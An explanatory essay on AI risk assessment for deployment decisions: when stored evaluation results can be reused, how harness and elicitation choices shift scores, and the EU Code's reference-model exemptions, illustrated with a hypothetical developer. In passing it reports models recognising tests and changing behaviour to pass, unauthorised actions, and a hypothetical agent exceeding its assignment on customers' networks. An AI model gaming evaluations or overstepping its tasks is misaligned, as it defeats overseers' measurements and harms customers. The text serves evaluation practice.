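# Stored and fresh risk assessments in decisions to deploy AI systems

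## The choice between a stored and a fresh risk assessment

A risk assessment of an AI system is an attempt to find out what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is, and whether the precautions against it would work. A thorough assessment takes weeks. Developers release new models every few months, and many are based on a model that has already been assessed. Whoever decides whether to deploy such a model can rely on the old results, order new tests, or combine the two.

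A *stored assessment* is completed earlier and kept for reuse. A *fresh assessment* is made for the decision at hand. It can be a quick test, mostly automated and finished within hours or days, or a full assessment, which takes weeks and covers risk scenarios, the model's abilities and tendencies, and the safeguards. People who evaluate AI systems have no established names for these two options. The terms "precomputed" and "on-the-fly" are borrowed from programming, where they describe the similar choice between saving an answer and working it out again each time.

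### Models and systems

People use "model" and "AI system" loosely, which matters when someone wants to reuse a test result. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, found no clear boundary between the two terms, and proposed one. They define a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. The system therefore includes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything, and any database from which the system fetches documents.

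The EU AI Act draws much the same line. A model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. According to European Commission guidance, an AI agent (software that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps) will usually count as a system for that reason. But the line is not entirely firm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary rulebook for developers of the most advanced models, counts versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. Sun and colleagues would put most of those differences in the system.

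A model that is harmless in one system can be harmful in another. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court held them at fault because components they had added drew the behaviour out of the underlying model. A test of the bare model might have missed the problem. An assessment also may not make clear whether it covers the model or the whole system. Google DeepMind published a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a stated setting. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. Anyone who added a tool would therefore not know whether the argument still applied.

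### Deployment decisions and who makes them

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes deployment as releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. A developer usually has several options. It can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to a limited group of customers, open it to the public through a website or a programming interface, or publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Some of these are easier to reverse than others. A developer can tighten the filters on a model it hosts or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied.

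Internal use sounds like the safe end of this range. It is also the end that outsiders know least about, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, even though developers often put their most advanced systems to work inside the company first. Some developers now treat it as a decision in its own right. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the same announcement its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law under which companies would assess risks before internal deployment and regulators could block it, as reported by Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. (Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, per WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training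 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*; that is a decision about development, which comes earlier.)

For now the developer usually decides. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A regulator can also decide, since the European Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

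A buyer, such as a hospital or a bank, has to choose whether to install a system. NIST, the US government's standards institute, lists buyers among the readers for its work on the statistics of AI tests. Buyers need this help because they mostly depend on the developer's stored results, published in a report called a system card. These reports can give few details about how the developer reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). However, a buyer can test the system in its own setting, as its staff will use it.

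### What an assessment measures

A *capability* is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a web server and breaking in through it. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, such as hallucinating (making things up), an example given by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The two need separate evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing that a system can complete a task does little to show when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed. The difference decided the outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra, which a test of ability alone would have recorded as an improvement. By Beaumont's account, the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which customers want, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour.

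The remedies also differ. NPR reports that when a model is very good at hacking or biology, developers may add a *safeguard*, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious code. A safeguard is a measure that keeps an ability or tendency from leading to harm. When a model lies or does things that nobody assigned to it, developers may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

A model's ability is hard to measure because its performance depends on how the testers set it to work. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by letting it retry a failed break-in with the error messages in front of it. The *harness* is the software around the model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions; a simple one passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that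 evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation changed performance on certain multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a low score alone whether the model or the harness is weak. For this reason, Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and to give it at least the tools it will have in expected use.

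Finally, a test result leads to action only if someone has set a *danger threshold*, which is a level of ability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must act. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes how OpenAI classed its GPT-5.5 model as "High" in April 2026 because of its test results, then added safeguards and opened a Trusted Access programme. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed a cyberattack exercise in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. No comparable procedure followed, because Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks.

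Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI developers also mostly set their limits on capabilities, as a stand-in for risk. This leaves out factors such as the number of attackers and how well their targets can defend themselves. An assessment can therefore show that a model has crossed a capability threshold without showing how often people will be harmed. US aviation instead limits the probability of harm. Failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours.

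### The table and the calculation

Before pocket calculators, an engineer who needed the sine of an angle looked it up in a printed table. This took seconds if the angle was listed. If it fell between two entries, the engineer estimated the sine from the neighbouring values and accepted a small error. If the angle was beyond the last page, or the engineer needed a function the table didn't cover, the engineer had to calculate the value, which was slower but possible for any angle.

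Stored assessments work like a lookup table. Each entry holds the results for one model, in one system, under certain conditions of use, and consulting it takes almost no time. If a new model has no entry but closely resembles a tested one, a decision-maker may estimate its risk from the tested model's results. The EU Code allows developers to do a version of this under set conditions. The estimate has an *approximation error*, the difference between it and the risk that a full assessment would find. A fresh assessment is like a calculation, which takes longer but can deal with a model that nobody has seen before.

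Unlike a correct calculation of a sine, which can be as precise as needed, a fresh evaluation of an AI system isn't guaranteed to give the right answer, because it samples only some of the tasks that people might set, with a few attempts at each and one harness. For example, GPT-5.5 had two completions in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that really succeeds 10% of the time would score two or more in about a quarter of such tests, and a model that really succeeds 40% of the time would score two or fewer in about a sixth of them. Ten attempts therefore do not reliably distinguish between these two models, even though they are very different models to release to the public.

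Statistical methods can at least estimate the size of this kind of error. Using data from 22 models on three widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), NIST has shown how to estimate a model's accuracy on questions beyond those in the test and how to state the uncertainty of that estimate. Such methods are still spreading. In 2026 NIST invited comments on draft guidance for automated tests, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

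Repeating a test does not correct errors that arise because the test leaves out something that matters. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a benchmark may also omit the users, permissions and combinations of components that shape a deployed system's behaviour. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that change their behaviour to pass.

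Stored risk assessments can have the same flaws as fresh ones, since each began as a fresh evaluation. A stored assessment may be based on eight weeks of careful work but describe a different model from the one being considered for deployment, while a fresh assessment describes the right model but may be based on three days of hurried work. If the two models are nearly identical, the stored assessment may well be more accurate.

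### A successor due in ten days

A hypothetical developer, Tern, spent eight weeks in the spring on a full risk assessment of its model, Tern 1, and then released it as a chat service with a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks. Tern's main measure of cyberattack risk is a simulated break-in to a company network. Tern 1 succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%, which is below the company's danger threshold of 20%.

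Tern 2 is now ready. Its engineers started from Tern 1's weights, kept the architecture and trained the model further on long programming jobs. The product team wants to sell it as an agent with memory that lasts between sessions and the ability to run commands on customers' computers. The release date is ten days away, which is realistic. An evaluator at Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Tern could release the model based on the spring results, spend the ten days on a quick test, postpone the launch for another full assessment, or start with a few customers while testing continues.

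The managers first need to know whether each stored result still applies to Tern 2. The extra training was in programming, so the spring findings on biology may still hold, although nobody has checked. The break-in score is much more doubtful, because the model has had more practice at a related skill and the system around it now includes tools for using that skill. The filter is unchanged, but its job is different. Tern tested it on what users type into a chat window, and the new risk lies partly in the commands that the model itself issues.

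If the managers use the spring score anyway, Tern has a *safety margin* of 14 percentage points, the gap between 6% and 20%, to absorb any error. Whether that is generous depends on how much scores change from one model to the next, and they can change a lot. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, failed all ten attempts at the exercise that Mythos Preview completed six times in ten. Tern 2 may be a much smaller step, but the managers would need evidence of that, and the spring file contains results for only one model.

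Tern might easily fit fifty automated runs of the break-in exercise into ten days, but it would need several of those days to rebuild the exercise so that Tern 2 has the memory and command access that customers will give it. If the team skips the rebuild to save time, its fresh result will be about a system that Tern does not intend to sell.

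## What a stored assessment covers and when it stops being valid

Tern's spring file records a break-in score of 6% for its first model. The score depends on the testers' choices as well as the model. Before Tern's managers reuse it, they need to know which version of the model the team tested, when, and in which harness; how much effort the team put into elicitation; which safeguards were in place; what conditions of use the test covered; and what measuring instrument (the tasks and scoring method) the team used. Together, these details define the *tested range*, which is the set of systems, capabilities and conditions of use to which a stored result applies. A change in any of them can change the score, sometimes by nearly as much as a new model would.

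### Harness, model version and elicitation effort

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. It shows unusually clearly how much a harness can change a score, though it doesn't measure danger. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored at best 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the "Provider Adapter" harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to keep. The adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, and the lower one about $26,000. A developer with a danger threshold of 80% on a test like this would have cleared Astra if it had used the standard harness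 and stopped it if it had used the adapter.

OpenAI had run into the same problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra showed a similar effect. OpenAI also uses these settings in its products, so the adapter score is probably the better guide to what customers will get. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

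People can easily mistake a gain from the harness for a gain from the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although Astra used an adapter and Sol used the standard harness. About 55 points of the 92-point difference remain when both models use the standard harness. The other 37 appeared when Astra moved to the adapter.

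Elicitation effort also affects scores, by an amount that depends on the harness. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapter. More reasoning did not always help, since in the standard harness Astra scored 35.2% at "none" and half that at "low". An evaluator who inherits a low-effort score therefore can't correct it by adding a fixed amount.

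### Safeguards, conditions of use and date

A test with a filter on measures the model and the filter together. The result goes out of date when the developer loosens the filter or someone finds a way around it. The result of a test with the filter off stays valid in both cases, but it doesn't measure how much protection the public gets. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which requires both kinds of test.

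A change in the conditions of use can leave a model's average score almost the same while changing its scores on individual questions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks, scores on individual questions typically moved by nearly seven percentage points, but the average typically moved by less than one because gains and losses cancelled out. The pairings share questions and related models, so they are not 32 independent confirmations. A developer that stored only averages would conclude that nothing had happened, and couldn't find out whether the losses fell on the questions that matter most for safety. Reynolds therefore wants developers to keep results for each question.

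A stored assessment can go out of date even if the system doesn't change, because users find better prompts and build better tools around it, and rival models improve. METR (2026) tracks the *time horizon* of AI models, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR first published the measure, so a finding that no model on the market can do a particular task can expire within months.

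### Corrections to the measuring instrument

A score can change even when the model, the harness and the users stay the same, because the evaluators find a fault in the test. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following its data too closely. The fix lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It had less effect on older models, so anyone who compares a corrected value with an uncorrected one will misjudge the progress between models.

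METR (2026) had already changed the task set two months earlier, in January, expanding it from 170 tasks to 228 and raising the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the uncertainty range for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, keeps results from the old and new sets separate, which is the right way to store them.

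FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, needed larger corrections. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had second reviewers check a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. In another analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious, which was still far too low. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of these errors were genuine. The revision of 12 June, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

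In a test of dangerous abilities, an error that lowers a model's score is worse than one that raises it, because a dangerous model can pass as harmless. METR's mistake made recent models look more capable than they were, but a wrong answer key usually makes a model look less capable, since it marks correct answers as failures. Tern's break-in exercise could have a fault of this kind, such as a practice server that nobody could have broken into. Samwald and colleagues require developers to give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find bugs that artificially lower a score.

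A developer that keeps a model's raw attempts can often correct an old result without running the model again. It can recalculate after an error in the statistics, or re-mark the stored answers after an error in the answer key. If the task itself was faulty, the developer has to run the model on the corrected version.

### Joining two sound results

A decision to deploy usually rests on several results together. Suppose that Tern also tested its filter in the spring, and that the filter blocked 95 of 100 harmful requests. It is tempting to multiply. If 5% of requests get through and the model succeeds 6% of the time, the remaining risk would seem to be 0.3%. Reynolds gives a principle that rules out this step unless Tern has further evidence:

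Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are inferences, Warr(C) means that the evidence for C is good enough for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the chain that runs C₁ and then C₂. In words, good evidence for each inference does not guarantee good evidence for the chain.

To check whether two inferences meet, Reynolds describes the source and the target of each with five fields:

⟨object, population, conditions, outcome, period⟩

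A stored assessment has five fields. They are the object (the system under test), the population (the rule that decides which cases count), the conditions (including prompts, tools and settings), the outcome (whatever the scorers recorded) and the period (the dates and the system version). When one inference builds on another, the target of the first must match the source of the second in all five fields, or someone must supply evidence to bridge the difference. Tern's filter test and break-in exercise don't match. The filter test measured whether requests that people typed into a chat window were blocked, while the break-in exercise measured whether the model's own attempts to enter a practice network succeeded. Nobody has measured how often a person who gets past the filter ends up with a working attack, so no evidence supports the figure of 0.3%.

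Some sellers of legal research tools made this sort of leap when they advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on databases of real legal sources. Reynolds recounts that Magesh and colleagues tested products from two of these companies, and both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The databases may have been excellent, but the sellers had offered no evidence about what the tools would output after searching them.

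Even when all five fields match, the chain can fail. To put numbers on an example that Reynolds gives, imagine two systems that draft legal memos and a group of lawyers who catch 90% of the defects overall. The weaker system makes 180 errors, mostly invented citations, and the lawyers catch 171. The stronger system makes 20, mostly omissions that are hard to notice, and the lawyers catch 9. The 90% average predicts that 2 of the stronger system's errors will reach clients, when in fact 11 do. Reynolds expresses the correct calculation as

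P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where B is a system's benchmark score, D is the state of its draft and Z is the state of the memo after review. The study of the lawyers supplies only P(Z | D), an average over systems, while the formula needs P(Z | D, B), which takes account of the system that wrote the draft. The same trap awaits a developer that reuses a safeguard's catch rate after upgrading the model, since a more capable model may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

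Reynolds concedes that the established theory of test validation, developed for educational and psychological tests, already has room for these checks, but he adds a procedure for carrying them out. His main worked case uses invented results, and he doesn't estimate how often real evaluations fail at the joins. He also admits that an evaluator can make a failing claim pass by narrowing it. Still, Tern's 0.3% shows how easily the error can get into a safety file, and comparing five fields takes very little effort.

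In Reynolds's account, evaluators who reassess a system after an update need to re-examine only the inferences whose object, conditions or assumptions the update changed. They can often reuse the task definitions, the rules for including cases, the reference answers, the scoring procedure and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. If the model has changed materially, they need new evidence for claims about its output. How much they retest should depend on the stakes, how much they can find out about the change, and how broad a use they want to approve. A hospital whose supplier won't freeze a version or explain an update should approve a narrower use or give only conditional approval.

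### When the EU Code requires an update

Under the EU Code, a developer of one of the most advanced models submits a Model Report to the European AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report has to justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

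- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as which tools it can reach) have changed or will change materially. Further training, extra tools or more computing power during use can each cause this.
- The use of the model, or the way in which people build it into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
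- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have materially weakened the tests as a guide to behaviour outside the test, have materially improved evaluation methods, or suggest for another reason that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

A correction as large as Epoch's could therefore require a new report on a model that has not changed. Tern might also need a new report if it gave memory and command access to its old model without changing the weights.

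When a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated report, it must finish that report and a full assessment before it puts the change on the market. It doesn't have to repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate, which is close to Reynolds's rule. For updates required on other grounds, the Code sets no fixed deadline and allows "a reasonable amount of time". Its glossary doesn't define "materially", so a developer has considerable discretion to decide that a change is too small to require an update.

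A reporting schedule partly makes up for this. If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than an accepted reference model for every identified risk. Developers must also keep their documentation for at least ten years after release, so their archives will accumulate many results that are no longer reliable.

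### What evaluators record about reuse

These checks all require a written record of how the test was run. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to establish what an evaluation report should contain. Their framework has a Lifecycle category, which covers access to the data and "later use & maintenance". In their online tool, a developer can state whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version. This entry gives readers the most direct warning against reusing an old result, but it is voluntary. The tool can't extract it from published sources and shows nothing if the developer leaves it blank.

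Other entries help a reader judge whether two results are comparable. They include the prompt template, the reasoning setting, the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The tool also matches different names for the same model, which may be listed as "gpt-4" in one source and as the dated version "gpt-4-0613" in another. Without the date, a reader can't tell which set of weights the evaluators tested.

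Published results rarely come with this information. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one of the minimum details needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. When developers and outsiders reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported results. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. These figures describe public reporting, mostly of ordinary benchmarks, but a developer's private risk files may be much fuller.

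### A record for one stored result

The table below is a record that Tern could have kept for its spring break-in score. The last three columns show what happens to each entry if Tern changes only the model, only the tools or only the users. "Keep" means Tern can copy the entry into its next record. "Check" means someone has to explain why the entry still holds, or run a small test. "Redo" means Tern needs a new entry.

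| Entry | Spring record | New model | New tools | New users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Tern 1, release build | Redo | Keep | Keep |
| Harness | Relays commands to a practice network, no memory between sessions | Keep | Redo | Keep |
| Elicitation effort | Retries with error messages, prompts tuned for Tern 1 | Redo | Check | Check |
| Safeguards | Filter off during the exercise; in a separate test it blocked 95 of 100 typed requests | Check | Redo | Check |
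| Conditions of use | Public chat service | Keep | Redo | Redo |
| Date | April | Check | Check | Check |
| Instrument | Practice network, definition of success, scoring script | Keep | Check | Keep |
| Score | 3 of 50 attempts (6%) | Redo | Redo | Check |
| Danger threshold | 20% | Keep | Check | Check |

The filter is a borderline case. If it checks only what users type, it will block the same requests whichever model is used, so the figure of 95 in 100 could still hold after a change of model. If it also checks the model's replies, a new model may phrase them in ways that the filter misses. In either case, the figure can't be reused if the model is given new tools, because the spring test included no commands issued by the model.

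New users don't change the model's ability, but they may be better than Tern's testers at drawing it out, in which case 6% is too low. They may also have more to gain from an attack, or be able to reach more vulnerable targets. A 20% threshold that made sense for the general public might then be too lenient.

The planned launch changes the model and the tools together, so Tern has to apply the stricter of the marks in those two columns to each entry. No entry is then marked simply "keep", and the score needs a new run unless Tern can show that Tern 2 in its new setting is close enough to what it tested in the spring. The practice network, the definition of success and the scoring script need only a check. They probably took much longer to build than fifty attempts take to run, and reusing them makes a fresh test feasible in ten days.

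## How to tell whether a new model is close enough to a tested one

Tern can skip some of the work on a new model if it can show that the model closely resembles one it has already assessed. Appendix 2 of the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out the test. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *reference model*, an already assessed model used for comparison, its developer gets several exemptions. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

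Developers apply the test to one risk at a time. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. A new model can be close enough to the old one for weapons risks but not for cyberattacks. Developers also have to compare individual versions, even though Samwald and colleagues elsewhere count versions with different tools as the same model. So if a version without extra tools passed, a developer can't treat a version with them as covered.

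### Which models can serve as a reference

A reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, the developer must have found the risk acceptable, and the European AI Office must have received the Model Report. Models that were on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 qualify on this point without meeting those conditions. Without this exception, developers would have had no reference models when the Code appeared, because no model could yet have gone through its process. As a result, some reference models may never have had the kind of assessment the Code now requires.

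In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of that summer's most advanced models. Their developers could still use these models as references for small, cheap ones, but they are of little use for a new flagship, which will score well above them.

The developer must also know the reference model well enough, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. Samwald and colleagues assume that developers know their own models this well. To use someone else's model as the reference, a developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights. This rules out most rivals' models, as well as downloadable models whose makers keep essential details private.

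Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risk is unacceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, applies this condition through a check of incident reports and of what monitoring has found since release. METR says the template doesn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

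Calling these models "safe" is slightly misleading, because the word means that the developer judged the risk acceptable with the safeguards in place. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity and still released it, with restrictions. Astra could in principle become a reference model. A successor with the same abilities but weaker filters would then be far more dangerous, and comparing only their abilities would miss this difference.

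### The three conditions

Once a developer has a reference model, it has to show three things about the new one:

1. *Scenarios.* After looking for risks afresh, the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. *Scores.* On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
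3. *Differences.* The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The score condition needs some tolerance to work, even though it sounds the most exact. Suppose a developer compares a model with an exact copy of itself on five benchmarks, and chance affects the answers. The copy has about an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark, so the probability that it scores higher on none of them is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. A rule with no tolerance would therefore reject an identical model about 97% of the time.

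Too much tolerance has the opposite effect, because it rewards developers for running small tests. If two models each answer 200 questions and get about half of them right, the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between their scores is roughly ±10 percentage points. A real increase of eight points could easily pass as noise. To narrow the range to ±2 points, the developer would need about 4,800 questions for each model. (These figures treat the two sets of answers as independent. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the range.)

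Appendix 2 deals with this by requiring a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. The Code gives no formula, but a developer could apply the margin like this:

(s_new − s_ref) + 1.96 × SE ≤ δ

s_new and s_ref are the new and old models' scores, SE is the standard error of the difference (a measure of how much chance could have moved it), and δ is the largest increase that the developer has shown to be harmless. Suppose the new model scores one point lower than the old one. The left side is then about 9 points with 200 questions and about 1 point with 4,800, so a developer that can justify a δ of 3 points would pass with the large test and fail with the small one. Justifying δ is the hard part because it requires evidence about how scores relate to harm.

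Developers may use light benchmarks, but they must follow the Code's general rules for evaluations when running them, including the requirement for serious elicitation. The conditions on scenarios and differences are looser. They depend on what the developer knows or can reasonably foresee, and a developer can satisfy them by argument, without measuring anything new.

### What the status saves, and how a model loses it

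A developer whose model counts as similarly safe doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release. After release, it doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, its written reasoning, or the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or, if all its models count as similarly safe, of its safety framework. If the model counts as similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to make the six-monthly updates either.

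Most of the developer's duties remain. It still has to identify risks, decide whether they are acceptable, maintain safeguards, monitor the model and report serious incidents. Its Model Report must explain how both models meet the criteria, so the AI Office can check the reasoning even if the public can't.

METR's template goes a little further than these exemptions. It allows "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that the new model stays within established bounds, and simpler reporting, but keeps full assessments for any risk where the models are not similar. The Code's exemptions don't include lighter internal testing, but METR's reading is reasonable because the Code lets developers match their scrutiny to the risk, and Appendix 2 mentions "reduced" parts of the full assessment. A developer that relies on this reading should still expect questions from the AI Office.

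A reference model can lose its status, for instance when an incident shows that its risks are greater than its developer believed. For every model that relied on the comparison, the developer then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the assessment work it skipped. A model could become obsolete in that time, before anyone finishes assessing it. But if a model's own risks become unacceptable during the grace period, the Code still requires the developer to act, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary.

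### A smaller sibling

Suppose Tern has signed the Code, filed its spring report on Tern 1, and now wants to release Tern Mini, a smaller model that it trained to imitate Tern 1's answers. Tern Mini will run in the same chat service behind the same filter. Tern runs a light benchmark for each of the four risks, with enough questions to keep the uncertainty within about two points.

| Risk | Light benchmark | Tern 1 | Tern Mini |
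|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Questions about laboratory work | 48% | 39% |
| Cyberattacks | Short hacking exercises | 35% | 22% |
| Loss of control | Long tasks without supervision | 27% | 15% |
| Manipulation | Attempts to change people's opinions | 31% | 34% |

The smaller model scores three points higher on manipulation. Tern's engineers had trained it to be warm and chatty, which probably made it more persuasive. Even if three points seems minor, Tern should assess the manipulation risk in full, because it has a plausible reason to think the increase is real and doesn't know how much harm it could do.

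Tern Mini's lower score on cyberattacks doesn't guarantee a lower risk per dollar. If it costs a tenth as much to run as Tern 1, an attacker can make ten attempts with it for the cost of one with Tern 1. At a 22% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be about 92%, against 35% for a single attempt with Tern 1. Real attempts at the same target are not independent, so 92% is too high, but the chance could still be above 35%. Samwald and colleagues list scalability among the sources of risk, so Tern should treat cheap mass attempts as a possible new scenario.

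The external filter is the same, but Tern also trained Tern 1 itself to decline harmful requests, and the new model may have copied this behavior imperfectly. The condition covers only *known* differences, so Tern has to deal with weaker refusals if it tests for them and finds them, but has nothing to declare if it never runs the test. A conscientious developer would run the test, which takes an afternoon, but the wording of the condition gives a less conscientious one a reason not to.

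Tern Mini is probably close enough to the tested model on weapons and loss of control if its refusals hold up. It might also be close enough on cyberattacks if Tern can answer the point about cost. Even a partial match would let Tern send its outside evaluators to the risks that remain in doubt.

### A successor with equal scores and new tools

Tern 2 is a harder case. Its extra programming practice suggests that its scores will differ from Tern 1's, but even if they were the same on all four benchmarks, Tern 2 would still have the memory and command access that Tern plans to sell with it.

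Tern 2 can carry out a cyberattack itself, whereas a person who obtained attack instructions from Tern 1 in the chat service had to carry them out. Tern 2 could also do damage when nobody intends an attack, by going beyond its assignment on a customer's network. These scenarios for cyberattacks and loss of control are materially different from Tern 1's, and Tern 2's command access is a known difference in affordances. Tern 2 is therefore not close enough to Tern 1 for either risk, whatever its scores.

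The new model's memory also makes it harder to reuse the earlier assessment of manipulation risk. The Code's description of that risk includes personalised targeting and conversations over many turns, and a model that remembers a user from week to week is better equipped for both. For weapons risk, Tern might persuade the AI Office that memory and the ability to run commands add little. But Tern would have to argue this, because an agent that can run scientific software for hours is not obviously equivalent to a chatbot that answers questions about it.

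The equal scores are also suspect. If Tern ran the benchmarks on the bare model, without the tools that the Code's elicitation rules call for, Tern 2's scores might rise once it can run commands and learn from the errors. Tern could easily check this by running the same benchmark with and without the tools. A large gap would show that Tern 2 isn't close enough to the tested model, but a small gap wouldn't be enough to show that it is, because the scenarios would still be new.

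### Two updates to released models

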